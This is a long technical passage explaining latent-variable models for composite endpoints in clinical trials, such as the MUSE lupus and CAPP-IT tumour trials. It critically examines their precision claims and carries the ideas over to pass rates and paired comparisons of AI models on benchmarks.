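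$f(y_1, y_2) \times P(Y_3 = w,\, Y_4 = k \mid y_1, y_2)$,

the normal density of the two continuous results multiplied by the probability of the observed BILAG grade $w$ and steroid result $k$, given those results. In a plot of the two latent scores, each combination of grade and steroid result is a rectangle. Grade C with the steroid condition met corresponds to $Y_3^*$ between $\tau_2$ and $\tau_3$ and $Y_4^*$ below 0. Its probability is the share of patients with $Y_3^* < \tau_3$ and $Y_4^* < 0$, minus the share with $Y_3^* < \tau_2$ and $Y_4^* < 0$. A rectangle closed on all four sides takes four such terms. Five grades and two steroid results make ten rectangles.

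The phrase "given those results" is how information passes between components. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the distances of the two continuous results from the means their equations predict, in standard deviations, and let $\mu_3$ be the mean from the BILAG equation. Once the two results are known, the expected latent BILAG score is

Given the two continuous results, the latent BILAG score has mean $\mu_3 + b_1 u_1 + b_2 u_2$, with $b_1 = \dfrac{\rho_{13} - \rho_{23}\rho_{12}}{1 - \rho_{12}^2}$ and $b_2 = \dfrac{\rho_{23} - \rho_{13}\rho_{12}}{1 - \rho_{12}^2}$. If the correlations are positive, a patient whose SLEDAI improved more than expected will probably have a better BILAG grade too. How well the continuous results predict the grade depends on the data. In the MUSE trial, McMenamin and colleagues estimated the correlations of the latent BILAG score with the SLEDAI and the physician's mark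 at 0.52 and 0.45. By the formula for the remaining variance, the two continuous results account for about a third of the variation in the latent BILAG score. They account for almost none of the variation in the steroid score, whose correlations with them were 0.003 and −0.03. The single-visit augmented binary method treats the steroid condition as independent of the SLEDAI, which was therefore nearly harmless in that trial.

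A computer finds the best parameter values by adjusting them repeatedly. McMenamin and colleagues have it search over unrestricted numbers and convert these into valid values, for instance with $\sigma_1 = e^{\omega_1}$, so that it never tries a negative standard deviation or a correlation of 1.2. The conversion keeps each correlation between −1 and 1 but does not guarantee that the correlations can all occur together. For example, no three variables can have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.9 and −0.9.

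### From the fitted model to a pass rate

A patient passes if all four scores are below their limits, $\eta_1$ to $\eta_4$. The trial's definition of a responder sets the first two, and the others are $\tau_4$ for BILAG and 0 for steroids. The probability of passing is a four-dimensional integral of the fitted normal density $f$:

$p = \int_{-\infty}^{\eta_1}\int_{-\infty}^{\eta_2}\int_{-\infty}^{\eta_3}\int_{-\infty}^{\eta_4} f(y_1, y_2, y_3^*, y_4^*)\; dy_4^*\, dy_3^*\, dy_2\, dy_1$.

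A patient's probability of passing depends on their starting values. McMenamin and colleagues calculate this probability twice for everyone in the trial, once as if the patient had received the drug and once as if on placebo, regardless of which they received. Averaging over all patients gives two pass rates, $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_0$, which can be compared as an odds ratio, a difference or a ratio. Because both averages cover the same patients, a chance imbalance in starting values between the arms does not distort the comparison.

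Wason and colleagues explain that the method gains precision because it in effect gives each patient a "response weight" that rises with the continuous score, instead of a 0 or a 1. This explanation is helpful but does not literally describe the lupus calculation, where a patient's predicted probability depends on the treatment and the patient's starting values. The patient's own final scores affect that probability only through the fitted parameters.

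The standard error comes from the delta method, a general way to carry uncertainty from a model's parameters over to anything calculated from them. If $g$ is the quantity of interest and $\nabla g$ lists how fast it changes with each parameter, then

$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g) \approx \nabla g^{\top}\, \mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta)\, \nabla g$,

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta)$ contains the variances and covariances of the parameter estimates. These come from the curvature of the likelihood at its peak, since a sharp peak means that the data determine the parameters well. In a few of the simulated trials, numerical error made the curvature matrix unusable, and McMenamin and colleagues replaced it with the nearest valid one. That gives a standard error, though not necessarily an accurate one.

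Other composite pass rules require integrating over a different region. McMenamin and colleagues mention rules under which a patient must meet only some of the criteria, and these rules require more complicated sums. Under EverydayBench's rule, 31 of the 625 possible combinations of four equally weighted ratings satisfy both the 85% average and the floor of 3. Each combination is a box in the space of the four latent scores, so the pass rate would be the sum of the probabilities of those 31 boxes.

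The preprint also proposes a check of the model's fit. For each patient, the analyst calculates how far the four observed results are from their predicted values, allowing for the correlations, and compares the squared distance with a chi-squared distribution. Many large distances suggest that the covariance matrix or the normality assumption is wrong. The comparison is approximate because a yes/no result takes only two values, so its distance from the prediction cannot follow a normal curve even when the model is right. McMenamin and colleagues judged the fit good in MUSE, but say that nobody can test joint normality directly when some scores are unobserved.

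### A worked example

Suppose an AI model writes reports, and each report receives an accuracy score and a rating for clarity from 1 to 5. A report passes if its accuracy is at least 70 and its clarity at least 4. Accuracy is normal with a mean of 74.2 and a standard deviation of 5, so the threshold is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean and 80% of reports reach it. The latent clarity score has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and these cut-points:

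| Clarity rating | Latent score | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −2.05 | 2% |
| 2 | −2.05 to −1.64 | 3% |
| 3 | −1.64 to −0.84 | 15% |
| 4 | −0.84 to 0.25 | 40% |
| 5 | above 0.25 | 40% |

Eighty percent of reports meet the accuracy criterion, and 80% meet the clarity criterion. A report passes if it meets both, which means both of its latent normal scores are above −0.84 standard deviations. If the scores are uncorrelated, the pass rate is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%. If their correlation is 0.6, the pass rate is 70%, even though each criterion's rate is still 80%. Reports that fail on accuracy are then more likely to fail on clarity too, so fewer reports fail at least one criterion.

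The likelihood for a single report shows how the data determine the correlation. Suppose a report has an accuracy of 79.2, one standard deviation above the mean. If the correlation is 0.6, the report's latent clarity score has an expected value of 0.6 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1 - 0.6^2} = 0.8$. The probability of a clarity score of 5 is then 67%, compared with 40% if the correlation is zero, so a 5 is evidence for a positive correlation. A 4 is weak evidence against one, because its probability is 30% if the correlation is 0.6 and 40% if it is zero. The fitted correlation is the value that maximizes the likelihood over all the reports.

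The effect of correlation on the pass rate grows with the number of components. In the last column below, a report must meet four criteria, 80% of reports meet each one, and every pair of scores has the same correlation.

| Correlation | Pass rate, two components | Pass rate, four components |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 41% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 70% | 59% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |

An analyst who multiplied the four separate rates would estimate 41% when the true rate was 59%. Even with two components, the error is 6 points, about as large as the standard error from counting passes among 77 outputs.

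In the same example, with two components and a correlation of 0.6, an error of 0.1 in the correlation changes the estimated pass rate by 1.3 points, and an error of 0.1 standard deviations in the mean accuracy changes it by 1.9 points. The delta method combines these sensitivities with the uncertainty in each parameter.

Correlation between components also affects how much data a comparison needs. McMenamin and colleagues calculated sample sizes for a four-component endpoint, assuming the treatment had the same small effect on every component. For 80% power, the trial needed 1,031 patients per arm if the components were uncorrelated, 687 if all the correlations were 0.5, and 589 if they were all 0.8.

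### Software and computing cost

McMenamin and colleagues wrote their own code in R and say that the likelihood must be tailored to each new endpoint. The number of categories in the ordinal component affected running time most. With three BILAG categories instead of five, there would be six rectangles to calculate instead of ten. Analysing 1,000 resampled versions of the MUSE data took 7 hours on 200 processor cores, or about 1.4 hours of processor time per version.

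If this takes too long, they suggest merging the least informative components into one yes/no indicator. McMenamin, Grayling and colleagues (2021) merged BILAG and the steroid condition this way in *Increasing power in the analysis of responder endpoints in rheumatology*, and the analysis took about five minutes. They lost little precision, since only a very small part of the gain in precision came from the five-level component in the sample-size paper's simulations.

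Their free web application, AugBin, and the matching R package fit the model without programming. The application accepts one or two continuous components and at most one binary one, so users have to merge any other components beforehand. It would not accept EverydayBench's ratings because none of them is continuous. An analyst with four ratings per output would need custom code to calculate probabilities for boxes with up to 16 corners. A second application, MultSampSize, estimates how many patients a future trial would need. It requires data from an earlier trial because the variance of the estimated pass rate depends on all the model's parameters.

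### Borrowing strength across groups

A basket trial tests one treatment in several diseases at once, with a small subtrial for each. A benchmark with several categories of task has a similar structure. Analysing each subtrial separately ignores what the diseases have in common, and pooling the subtrials hides any differences between them. *Augmented binary method for basket trials (ABBA)* (Cherlin and Wason, 2025) combines the latent-variable model with a compromise between separate and pooled analysis.

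Their endpoint has one continuous component, a disease score, and one binary component, whether the patient avoided rescue medication and stayed on treatment. Within each subtrial, the model is the two-component version of the one above. The treatment effects in the subtrials come from a common normal distribution, whose standard deviation determines how much the subtrials influence each other. If the standard deviation is small, the model pulls each subtrial's estimate strongly towards the common mean.

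The Bayesian analysis starts with prior distributions, which describe plausible parameter values before the data are considered, and uses the data to update them. The prior for the correlation is concentrated on weak values, with 96% of its probability between −0.6 and 0.6. Cherlin and Wason simulated a correlation of 0.3, which is well within this range. If the correlation were much stronger and there were few patients, the prior would pull the estimate towards zero, which would also shift the estimated pass rate.

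In the main simulations, each trial had three subtrials of 50 patients, half of them on the treatment. When the treatment improved both components equally in every subtrial, and raised the response rate from 19% to 39%, the average power was:

| | Subtrials analysed separately | Information shared |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail results only | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Latent-variable model | 0.70 | 0.87 |

Modelling the components raised the power more than sharing information did, and the two together worked best. With twice as many patients, the pass/fail analysis with sharing reached a power of only about 0.65. Across all eight scenarios, the latent-variable model with sharing gave 95% intervals 17% to 25% narrower than those from the pass/fail analysis with sharing.

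Some of the gain in power depends on how the analyst summarises the effect. In a preprint of the same name, Cherlin and Wason (2024) computed the log odds ratio from the average pass probability in each arm, while the published version combines individual patients' log odds ratios. In a scenario where only the continuous component improved, switching to the published definition raised the true log odds ratio from about 0.99 to 1.35 for the same simulated patients. The latent-variable model's power rose from about 0.72 to 0.89, and that of the pass/fail analysis stayed near 0.53. In another scenario, where the starting values had no effect on the continuous component, the true log odds ratio was 0.67 in both versions and the power hardly changed. The preprint's definition is closer to a comparison of pass rates, so its smaller gain is more relevant to benchmarks.

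Sharing can also cause errors. When the treatment worked in only two of the three subtrials, the latent-variable model wrongly found a benefit in the other one 9% of the time with sharing, compared with 3% when it analysed the subtrials separately. The rates for the pass/fail analysis were similar (8% and 2%). When the treatment worked in only one subtrial, sharing reduced the latent-variable model's power to detect the benefit from 0.62 to 0.51.

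Cherlin and Wason also combined two real trials of the drug ustekinumab, with 151 patients with rheumatoid arthritis and 268 with psoriatic arthritis, as if they were one basket trial. The latent-variable model's intervals were 19% to 39% narrower than those from pass/fail results. The largest reduction was for the rarest response, which 5 of 50 patients reached on placebo and 16 of 101 on the drug. This fits the theory for a single threshold, where the gain is larger when the threshold is in the tail. Sharing information between the trials narrowed the model's intervals by only another 3% to 7%. Two trials provide very little evidence about how much effects vary between diseases, so the amount of sharing depended mainly on the prior.

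## Simulated trials and re-analysed clinical trials

In a simulated trial, the statistician chooses the true response rate and can check how close each method comes to it, but the simulated scores usually follow the distribution that the model assumes. Scores from real trials were not generated to fit a model, but their true response rates are unknown, so a re-analysis can show that an interval is narrower but not that it contains the true rate.

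### Trials with one continuous component

Wason and Seaman simulated each of their cancer trials 5,000 times, with 50 or 75 patients per arm. The augmented binary method usually gave a confidence interval 17% narrower than counting responders did, but this fell to 14% when larger tumours made other kinds of failure more likely.

The gain was largest when only a fifth of patients responded, but coverage (the share of intervals that contain the true value) was also lowest there, at 92.4%. The median tumour had grown by 20%, so the 30% shrinkage required for success was far out in the tail of the fitted curve. Counting any shrinkage as a success raised coverage to 94.5%. Cherlin and Wason found a similar shortfall in their basket trials, where coverage in one subtrial fell to 91.4% when only the other two subtrials' patients benefited.

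Logistic regression on the pass/fail results had slightly more power than the augmented binary method when both treatments worked very well, with median shrinkages of 63% and 82%. Most patients who avoided other failures were far past the shrinkage threshold, so response depended largely on new tumours and toxicity, for which the augmented binary method used only yes/no data. It also had to estimate 14 parameters, while the logistic regression had three. When response required a larger shrinkage, the augmented binary method again had more power.

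Wason and Seaman also tried a test that Karrison and colleagues proposed in 2007. It compares tumour shrinkage directly and assigns the worst shrinkage in the trial to every patient who failed for another reason. This test had the most power when the new treatment mainly prevented those other failures, and the least when the treatment only shrank tumours. When the treatment did both, the test's power was 64%, compared with 69% for the augmented binary method. The test is easier to run, but it does not estimate a response rate.

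The developers disagree about how much the method depends on the logarithm of tumour size being normally distributed. Wason and Seaman report that it was generally robust when this assumption failed. Lin and Wason (2017), in *Improving phase II oncology trials using best observed RECIST response*, cite the same paper as showing that the method can be "quite sensitive" to such departures. Their own simulations all use normal tumour data and extend the method to more than two visits. With 75 patients, the intervals were 12% to 18% narrower than those from counting. Coverage of the full version fell from 94.7% with two visits to 92.6% with four, while a simplified version stayed between 94% and 95%.

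### Very small trials

McMenamin, Berglind and Wason (2018), in *Improving the analysis of composite endpoints in rare disease trials*, tested the augmented binary method on samples of 30 to 80 patients drawn from OSKIRA-1, a trial of the drug fostamatinib in rheumatoid arthritis. A patient counted as a responder if a continuous score improved by at least 20% and the patient neither needed restricted medication nor left the trial. To measure false positives, McMenamin and colleagues shuffled the treatment labels, which removes any treatment effect but preserves the distribution of patient outcomes.

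In small samples, a logistic regression can break down when a combination of variables predicts the outcome perfectly. With 30 patients, 11% of the uncorrected analyses gave an interval for the difference in response rates that was more than 100 percentage points wide. Firth's correction, which penalises extreme coefficients, eliminated these cases. It also brought the false-positive rate for the difference in response rates, which had been 6% to 8%, close to the intended 5%. With the correction applied to both methods, the latent-variable method's intervals were 17% to 18% narrower than the binary method's, equivalent to needing 32% fewer patients for the same precision.

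The reported gain in power is too large to come from the narrower intervals alone. On the log-odds scale, power ranged from 20% to 55% for the augmented binary method and from 12% to 20% for the binary method. If both methods estimated the same effect, an interval 17% narrower would raise a power of 20% to only about 27%. Most of the remaining gain must therefore come from the augmented binary method estimating a larger effect in OSKIRA-1, and nobody knows which estimate was closer to the truth. In a fully simulated example, where the two methods gave similar estimates, the saving was 38%.

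Hashibe, Hongo and Shinozaki (2026), in *Caveats on Using Firth's Penalization in the Model‐Based Regression Standardization*, warn that Firth's correction introduces bias when the analyst averages predicted probabilities over patients. The augmented binary method takes this average to obtain a response rate.

### Simulations with four components

To test the latent-variable method, McMenamin and colleagues simulated 5,000 trials of 300 patients each, with correlations based on the MUSE lupus trial. The true response rates were 28% on placebo and 38% on the drug, an odds ratio of about 1.6. They then moved the limits for some components so far out that every patient met them, so only the remaining components, called the driving components, determined who responded.

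| Driving components | Median relative precision against the binary method | Rough theoretical ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Two continuous, one ordinal, one binary | 8 (range 2.5 to 17.5) | 3 |
| One continuous, one binary | 5 (range 1 to 12) | 2 |
| One binary | 1.5 | 1.6 |

In the first case, the method had close to 100% power for odds ratios above 1.6. Its mean squared error, which combines bias and variance, was about 6.5 times smaller than that of either alternative. The augmented binary method did much worse, with coverage of about 91%. It lost all its gain in precision when 82% of patients met the criterion for the one continuous component it kept.

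The last column of the table comes from the theory of thresholds and assumes that the analyst can see every latent score. Suppose four independent components are each met by 74% of patients, so that 30% respond. With known standard deviations, each component's estimated rate has variance $\phi(0.64)^2/n = 0.105/n$. The product of the four rates has variance

$4 \times (0.74^3)^2 \times 0.105/n \approx 0.069/n$,

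compared with $0.21/n$ for the count, which is a relative precision of 3. Positive correlations like those in the simulations lower it to about 2. Adjusting for starting values could raise it somewhat, but not to 8.

The result for the binary component alone is just as hard to explain. A relative precision of 1.5 is almost what an analyst would get by observing the latent score directly. But the method uses only a yes or no for that component, and at the simulated correlations the other three components account for only about 16% of the variation in the latent score. The gain in precision should therefore be close to zero.

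Only a biased method can be this precise in large samples. The estimates were biased towards no effect, and more so for larger effects, even though the simulated data satisfied every assumption of the model. One possible cause is that the fitting routine stopped too early. Estimates would then stay near their starting values, which would reduce their variance and could pull large effects towards zero. The published results do not show whether this happened. Until someone repeats the simulations from several sets of starting values, the medians of 8 and 5 are poor guides to how far the method can reduce the number of patients a trial needs.

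### Simulations with skewed scores

McMenamin and colleagues also tested the method on scores that were not jointly normal. They drew the errors from a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that leans to one side by an amount set by a shape parameter. A shape of 0 gives the normal curve. The preprint by McMenamin and colleagues gives results from 1,000 simulated trials of 300 patients for each of four cases:

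| Skewed scores | Shape | Bias in log odds ratio | Coverage | Power, latent-variable method | Power, binary method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.1 | −0.173 | 55.6% | 90% | 49% |
| The two latent scores | 0.1 | −0.103 | 81.1% | 96% | 47% |
| The two latent scores | 0.05 | −0.068 | 88.4% | 98% | 50% |
| The two latent scores, no true effect | 0.05 | −0.033 | 93.3% | – | – |

The true log odds ratio in the first three cases was a little under 0.5, so the worst bias reduced the estimated effect by about a third. This bias came from the treatment arm, where the method estimated a response rate of 33.0% with all four scores skewed, against a true rate of 36.5%. Its placebo estimate was nearly right (26.3% against 25.9%). The estimates still varied much less than the binary method's, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 against 0.25, so their mean squared error remained the lowest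 in every case.

McMenamin and colleagues found coverage of between 94% and 96% when they measured it around the average estimate instead of the true effect. The intervals were therefore wide enough for the variation between trials, but bias centred them in the wrong place. They note that this bias makes the estimated effect conservative, which is somewhat reassuring for a drug regulator but doesn't help someone who wants to know how many patients respond.

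These tests contain very little skew. In the most skewed of the four cases, the usual coefficient of skewness is about 0.002, compared with 0 for a normal distribution and 2 for an exponential one. Skew that small would be hard to detect even in a million scores and should barely affect a model that assumes normality. The skew-normal distribution also has a shifted mean, by up to 0.17 standard deviations here. The model's intercepts and cut-points should absorb this shift unless the fitting routine stopped early, which is also a suspicion in the main simulations.

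The drop in coverage to 56% is therefore weak evidence that slight skew ruins the method, and the low variance is equally weak evidence that the gains would survive strong skew. McMenamin and colleagues did not simulate heavy tails, skew strong enough to see in a plot, distributions with several peaks, or point masses, where many patients share exactly the same score.

### The MUSE lupus trial

McMenamin and colleagues then re-analysed MUSE, using the 95 patients on 300 mg of anifrolumab and the 87 on placebo whose data they were able to use. All three methods favoured the drug:

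| Method | Response, drug | Response, placebo | Log odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard binary | 38.2% | 22.4% | 0.763 (0.078 to 1.449) |
| Augmented binary | 32.4% | 21.1% | 0.580 (0.139 to 1.021) |
| Latent-variable | 31.1% | 19.9% | 0.641 (0.217 to 1.072) |

The binary method gives an odds ratio of 2.1 (interval 1.1 to 4.3), and the latent-variable method gives 1.9 (interval 1.2 to 2.9). The second estimate is about 2.5 times as precise, so a trial analysed with the latent-variable method could reach the same precision as the binary method with 60% fewer patients.

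The two methods agree less well on the response rates themselves. Among patients on the drug, the binary method gives 38% (34 of the 89 with a SLEDAI result), 7 points more than the latent-variable estimate. Both estimates come from the same patients, so they should differ by less than estimates from separate trials would. If the latent-variable model were correct and 2.5 times as precise as the binary method, the difference would have a standard error of about 4 points. A 7-point gap is therefore a warning sign, though not proof that the model is wrong.

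The SLEDAI may be responsible, since both methods that fit a normal curve to it gave lower response rates than the count. Patients pass if their total falls by at least 4 points, and several symptoms, including arthritis, are worth exactly 4. If many patients improved by exactly that amount, a smooth curve cut at −4 would count only about half of them as responders. McMenamin and colleagues report that the continuous outcomes were normally distributed and that the model fitted well, but an overall check of fit can easily miss a cluster at the threshold. Such an error partly cancels when the analyst compares two arms, but not when the analyst estimates the response rate in one arm.

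To correct for bias, McMenamin and colleagues drew 1,000 new samples of 182 patients from the trial, with replacement, and refitted the models to each. The average log odds ratio from the latent-variable method was 0.682, which is 0.04 above the original estimate, and they treat this increase as a correction. The usual bootstrap correction would instead subtract 0.04 from the original estimate, giving 0.60, because if resampled estimates are on average higher than the original, the original is probably too high by about the same amount. Neither correction reliably removes an error from assuming the wrong distribution, because every refitted model is based on the same assumption.

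The resampled intervals also cast some doubt on the figure of 2.5. Their widths imply that the latent-variable method was 2.8 times as precise as the binary method and the augmented binary method 2.0 times as precise, whereas the original intervals gave 2.5 and 2.4. A rough calculation from the response rates on the individual components gives only about 1.7 for the latent-variable method. The saving in patients may therefore be closer to 40% than to 60%, which would still be substantial.

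### Driving components

In MUSE, almost every patient met two of the four criteria:

| Criterion | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| SLEDAI down by at least 4 points | 58 of 89 (65%) | 41 of 76 (54%) |
| Physician's assessment no worse | 87 of 89 (98%) | 75 of 76 (99%) |
| BILAG no worse | 86 of 89 (97%) | 72 of 76 (95%) |
| Steroid dose reduced and kept low | 53 of 95 (56%) | 37 of 87 (43%) |
| All four | 34 of 95 (36%) | 18 of 87 (21%) |

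McMenamin and colleagues found that the SLEDAI and the steroid condition entirely determined who responded. For example, every patient who failed on the physician's assessment also failed on the SLEDAI. The physician's assessment is continuous, but knowing its exact value hardly helps to estimate the response rate. A small shift in the average assessment would move very few patients across the limit, and most of those would fail anyway.

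This explains why the augmented binary method did nearly as well as the full model in the original analysis. Its merged yes/no indicator is almost the same as the steroid condition in MUSE. The small number of driving components also explains part of the difference between the simulated median of 8 and the 2.5 in the real trial. A fairer comparison is with the simulations in which one continuous and one binary component drove the response, where the median was 5. The rest of the difference may be due to the simulations, since the MUSE result is much closer to the theoretical ceiling of about 2.

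Larger trials show the same pattern. McMenamin and colleagues cite a 2018 review by Kalunian and colleagues of two phase 3 lupus trials with 2,262 patients, where a response required a SLEDAI improvement of at least 5 points. After a year, 32.8% of patients had responded. The others failed for these reasons:

- 31% did not improve enough on the SLEDAI.
- 19.1% dropped out.
- 16.5% broke the rules on other medication.
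- 0.5% met all the other requirements but got worse on BILAG or the physician's assessment.

BILAG and the physician's assessment therefore changed the result for about 11 of 2,262 patients. They may still be worth keeping for clinical reasons, but they are unlikely to add precision. More than a third of all patients were counted as failures because of medication or dropout, which the trial recorded only as yes or no.

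The method works best when several continuous components drive the endpoint. *Jointly modeling multiple endpoints for efficient treatment effect estimation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about the related problem of using secondary outcomes to estimate the effect on a primary outcome more precisely. Continuous outcomes tended to add the most information, so the paper recommends considering them before binary or ordinal ones.

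### Planning a smaller trial

A more precise analysis can reduce the size of the next trial. In their sample-size paper, McMenamin and colleagues calculate the number of patients per arm as

$n = \dfrac{2\sigma^2 (z_{1-\beta} + z_{\alpha})^2}{\delta^2}$,

where $\delta$ is the difference in response rates that the trial should detect and $\sigma^2/n$ is the variance of the estimated response rate in one arm. The two $z$ values depend on the desired power and significance level. The formula is the familiar one for comparing two proportions, except that $\sigma^2$ comes from a latent-variable model fitted to an earlier trial. They checked it on 100,000 simulated datasets per scenario, and power for composite endpoints was within 0.2 points of the intended 80%. Those datasets came from the same normal model, so they test the formula and not the assumption of normality.

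The software tutorial by McMenamin and colleagues applies the method to MUSE, with BILAG and the steroid condition merged. A new trial would need 50 patients per arm with the latent-variable method, and 135 with the binary method, to detect a difference of 14 points with 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level. The sample-size paper gives the same sample sizes for 88% power, but the standard formula gives about 80% power for 135 patients per arm.

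The binary method estimated the effect at 14 points, and the latent-variable model estimated it at 11 (35.1% against 24.0%). If 11 is right, a trial with 50 patients per arm would have only about 63% power, and reaching 80% would take about 80 per arm. The binary method would then need about 215 per arm, so the proportional saving is the same. But a sponsor who combined the binary method's larger effect with the latent-variable model's smaller variance would recruit too few patients. McMenamin and colleagues also suggest the safer option of recruiting as many patients as the binary method requires and accepting the extra power.

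### Re-analysed tumour trials

Wason and Seaman applied their method to CAPP-IT, a trial that gave patients on the chemotherapy drug capecitabine either vitamin B6 (pyridoxine) or placebo. The response rate could be counted for only 41 patients in each arm, because the others had dropped out. The model also used the available measurements from those who left, for a total of 49 patients on placebo and 50 on vitamin B6. Wason and Seaman tried three definitions of success:

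| Tumour change required | Arm | Count (95% interval) | Augmented binary method (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage over 30% | Placebo | 14.6% (6.9 to 28.4) | 14.3% (8.0 to 24.1) |
| Shrinkage over 30% | Vitamin B6 | 12.2% (5.3 to 25.5) | 6.8% (3.4 to 13.4) |
| Any shrinkage | Placebo | 17.1% (8.5 to 31.3) | 23.9% (14.9 to 36.0) |
| Any shrinkage | Vitamin B6 | 17.1% (8.5 to 31.3) | 19.1% (11.5 to 29.9) |
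| Growth under 20% | Placebo | 22.0% (12.0 to 36.7) | 28.5% (18.4 to 41.3) |
| Growth under 20% | Vitamin B6 | 22.0% (12.0 to 36.7) | 26.2% (17.0 to 38.0) |

In the first row, the two estimates are almost equal and the model's interval is 25% narrower. In the second, the estimate falls by nearly half, from 12.2% to 6.8%. Five patients on vitamin B6 had responded, three of them narrowly, and only one had narrowly failed to respond, so the model treats the three narrow successes as partly luck. That is sensible if tumour shrinkage follows a normal curve, but the trial data are not enough to tell which estimate is closer to the truth.

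The table also gives some indication of how well the normal curve fits. When the requirement drops from a 30% shrinkage to any shrinkage, the counted successes rise by only three patients across both arms. The model's estimates rise by 9.6 and 12.3 percentage points, or about nine patients out of 82. With so few patients, the mismatch could be due to chance or to how the model handles dropouts. It could also mean that fewer tumours shrank by a small amount than a normal curve implies.

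Lin and Wason's example, the colon cancer trial HORIZON II, was much larger, with 1,039 patients in three arms. For placebo patients with two follow-up visits, the interval for the response rate was 0.113 wide from counting, 0.073 from the full model and 0.086 from the simplified version. The full model therefore narrowed the interval by 35% and the simplified version by 24%, compared with about 15% in the corresponding simulations. Part of the extra gain probably comes from patients who left early, because the model can use their earlier scans.

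When Lin and Wason shuffled the treatment labels 5,000 times, the simplified method found a false difference in 5.6% of comparisons with the lower dose and 5.2% with the higher one, close to the intended 5%. *Improving the power of clinical trials of rheumatoid arthritis* used the same procedure on OSKIRA-1. Shuffling is a good test for false positives because it keeps any skew and clustering in the real scores. But it also gives both arms the same distribution, so any error in the estimated response rate is the same on average in each arm and cancels out of the difference, which means a method could pass this test even if it misstated every response rate.

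A more direct check would be to draw many small samples from a large trial and see which method's estimates are closer to the response rate counted in the whole trial. McMenamin and colleagues drew such samples from OSKIRA-1 but used them to study power, false positives and the width of intervals. Evidence is also unlikely to come from trials that planned to use the augmented binary method from the start. In 2020 Wason and colleagues suspected that no clinical field was using the method, because so few papers had cited it.

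## How benchmark data differ from trial data

To apply the clinical model to a benchmark, an analyst treats each task as a patient, each AI model as a treatment, and each rubric component as a clinical measure. The rubric is the written guide that describes what earns each score.

| Trial | Benchmark | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Task | Many AI models can attempt the same task, several times each |
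| Treatment arm | AI model | Every arm contains the same "patients" |
| Clinical measure | Rubric component | It may exist for one task only |
| Definition of a responder | Composite pass rule | A strong component may make up for a weak one |
| Hospital | Source of the task, such as a code repository | A few sources may supply most of the tasks |

### Every AI model attempts the same tasks

Each patient in MUSE received either the drug or placebo, so the two arms contained different people. In EverydayBench, all 23 configurations (an AI model in a particular agent program at a particular effort setting) attempted the same 77 tasks. A hard task tends to lower the scores of all configurations, so scores are correlated across AI models. The clinical model has no term for this correlation because it treats patients as independent.

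The missing term is a task effect. Let $Y^*_{imk}$ be the latent score of AI model $m$ on component $k$ of task $i$, with higher scores better:

$Y^*_{imk} = \mu_{mk} + u_{ik} + \varepsilon_{imk}$.

Here $\mu_{mk}$ is the AI model's average on that component, $u_{ik}$ is how easy the task is for every AI model, and $\varepsilon_{imk}$ is everything else. If the total variance is $s^2$ and a share $r$ of it is due to the task, then $u$ has variance $rs^2$ and $\varepsilon$ has variance $(1-r)s^2$.

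If two AI models attempted separate sets of $n$ tasks, each mean would have variance $s^2/n$, and the difference between them would have variance $2s^2/n$. When they attempt the same tasks, the task effects appear in both means and cancel:

$\bar Y^*_{1k} - \bar Y^*_{2k} = \mu_{1k} - \mu_{2k} + \bar\varepsilon_{1k} - \bar\varepsilon_{2k}$.

Only the two error terms remain, so the variance is $2s^2(1-r)/n$. With $r = 0.6$, this is $0.8s^2/n$, compared with $2s^2/n$ for a comparison on separate tasks, which would need 2.5 times as many tasks to be as precise.

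That happens to equal the relative precision in MUSE, but it is unrelated to recovering information from a threshold. Pass/fail results gain from pairing too. The table gives the standard error of the difference between two AI models that each pass about half of 77 tasks, assuming that passing depends on whether one normally distributed score meets a threshold and that $r = 0.6$.

| | Separate tasks | Same tasks |
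|---|---|---|
| Counting passes | 8.1 points | 6.2 points |
| Normal model of the scores | 6.4 points | 4.1 points |

Pairing alone makes the count slightly more precise than an unpaired model of the scores. The paired model is 2.3 times as precise as a paired count, which is the fair comparison. It would look 3.9 times as precise next to an ordinary logistic regression, which ignores the pairing. The ratio of 2.3 is higher than the 1.57 for a single AI model because the threshold also lowers the correlation between the two sets of results, from 0.6 for the scores to 0.41 for the passes and fails, so less of the task effect cancels.

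Pairing helps most when the AI models are alike. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of AI models and found that the paired variance is usually close to $p(1-p)/n$, about half of what separate tasks would give. At a pass rate of 50%, this corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.7. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) studied much more similar pairs, each consisting of a language model and a compressed copy of it. Over 1,707 comparisons, pairing reduced the number of questions needed to show equivalence by a factor of 4.2, ranging from 2.3 to 14.7 across benchmarks. The number of questions needed depends on how often the two models disagree, not on how hard the questions are. The difficult science test GPQA needed 749 questions and the easier MMLU needed 2,164, because compression changed more of the MMLU answers.

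The standard test for comparing two AI models' passes and fails on the same tasks is McNemar's. It uses only the tasks where one model passes and the other fails, and checks whether those tasks split evenly between the two models, allowing for chance. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler et al., 2026) uses an exact one-sided version to test whether an optimised model has lost accuracy. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulates small evaluations, with 15 to 100 items, and finds that the best confidence interval for paired passes and fails is Bonett and Price's, which adds one imaginary task to each type of disagreement before applying the usual formula.

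The leader and runner-up in EverydayBench passed 42 and 38 tasks. If they disagreed on 20 tasks, 12 of which only the leader passed, the Bonett–Price interval for the difference in their pass rates would run from −7 to 17 points, compared with −11 to 21 points for independent results. A version of McNemar's test that Arawjo recommends would give a p-value of 0.38. These figures take a minute to calculate, and a latent-variable model has to improve on them.

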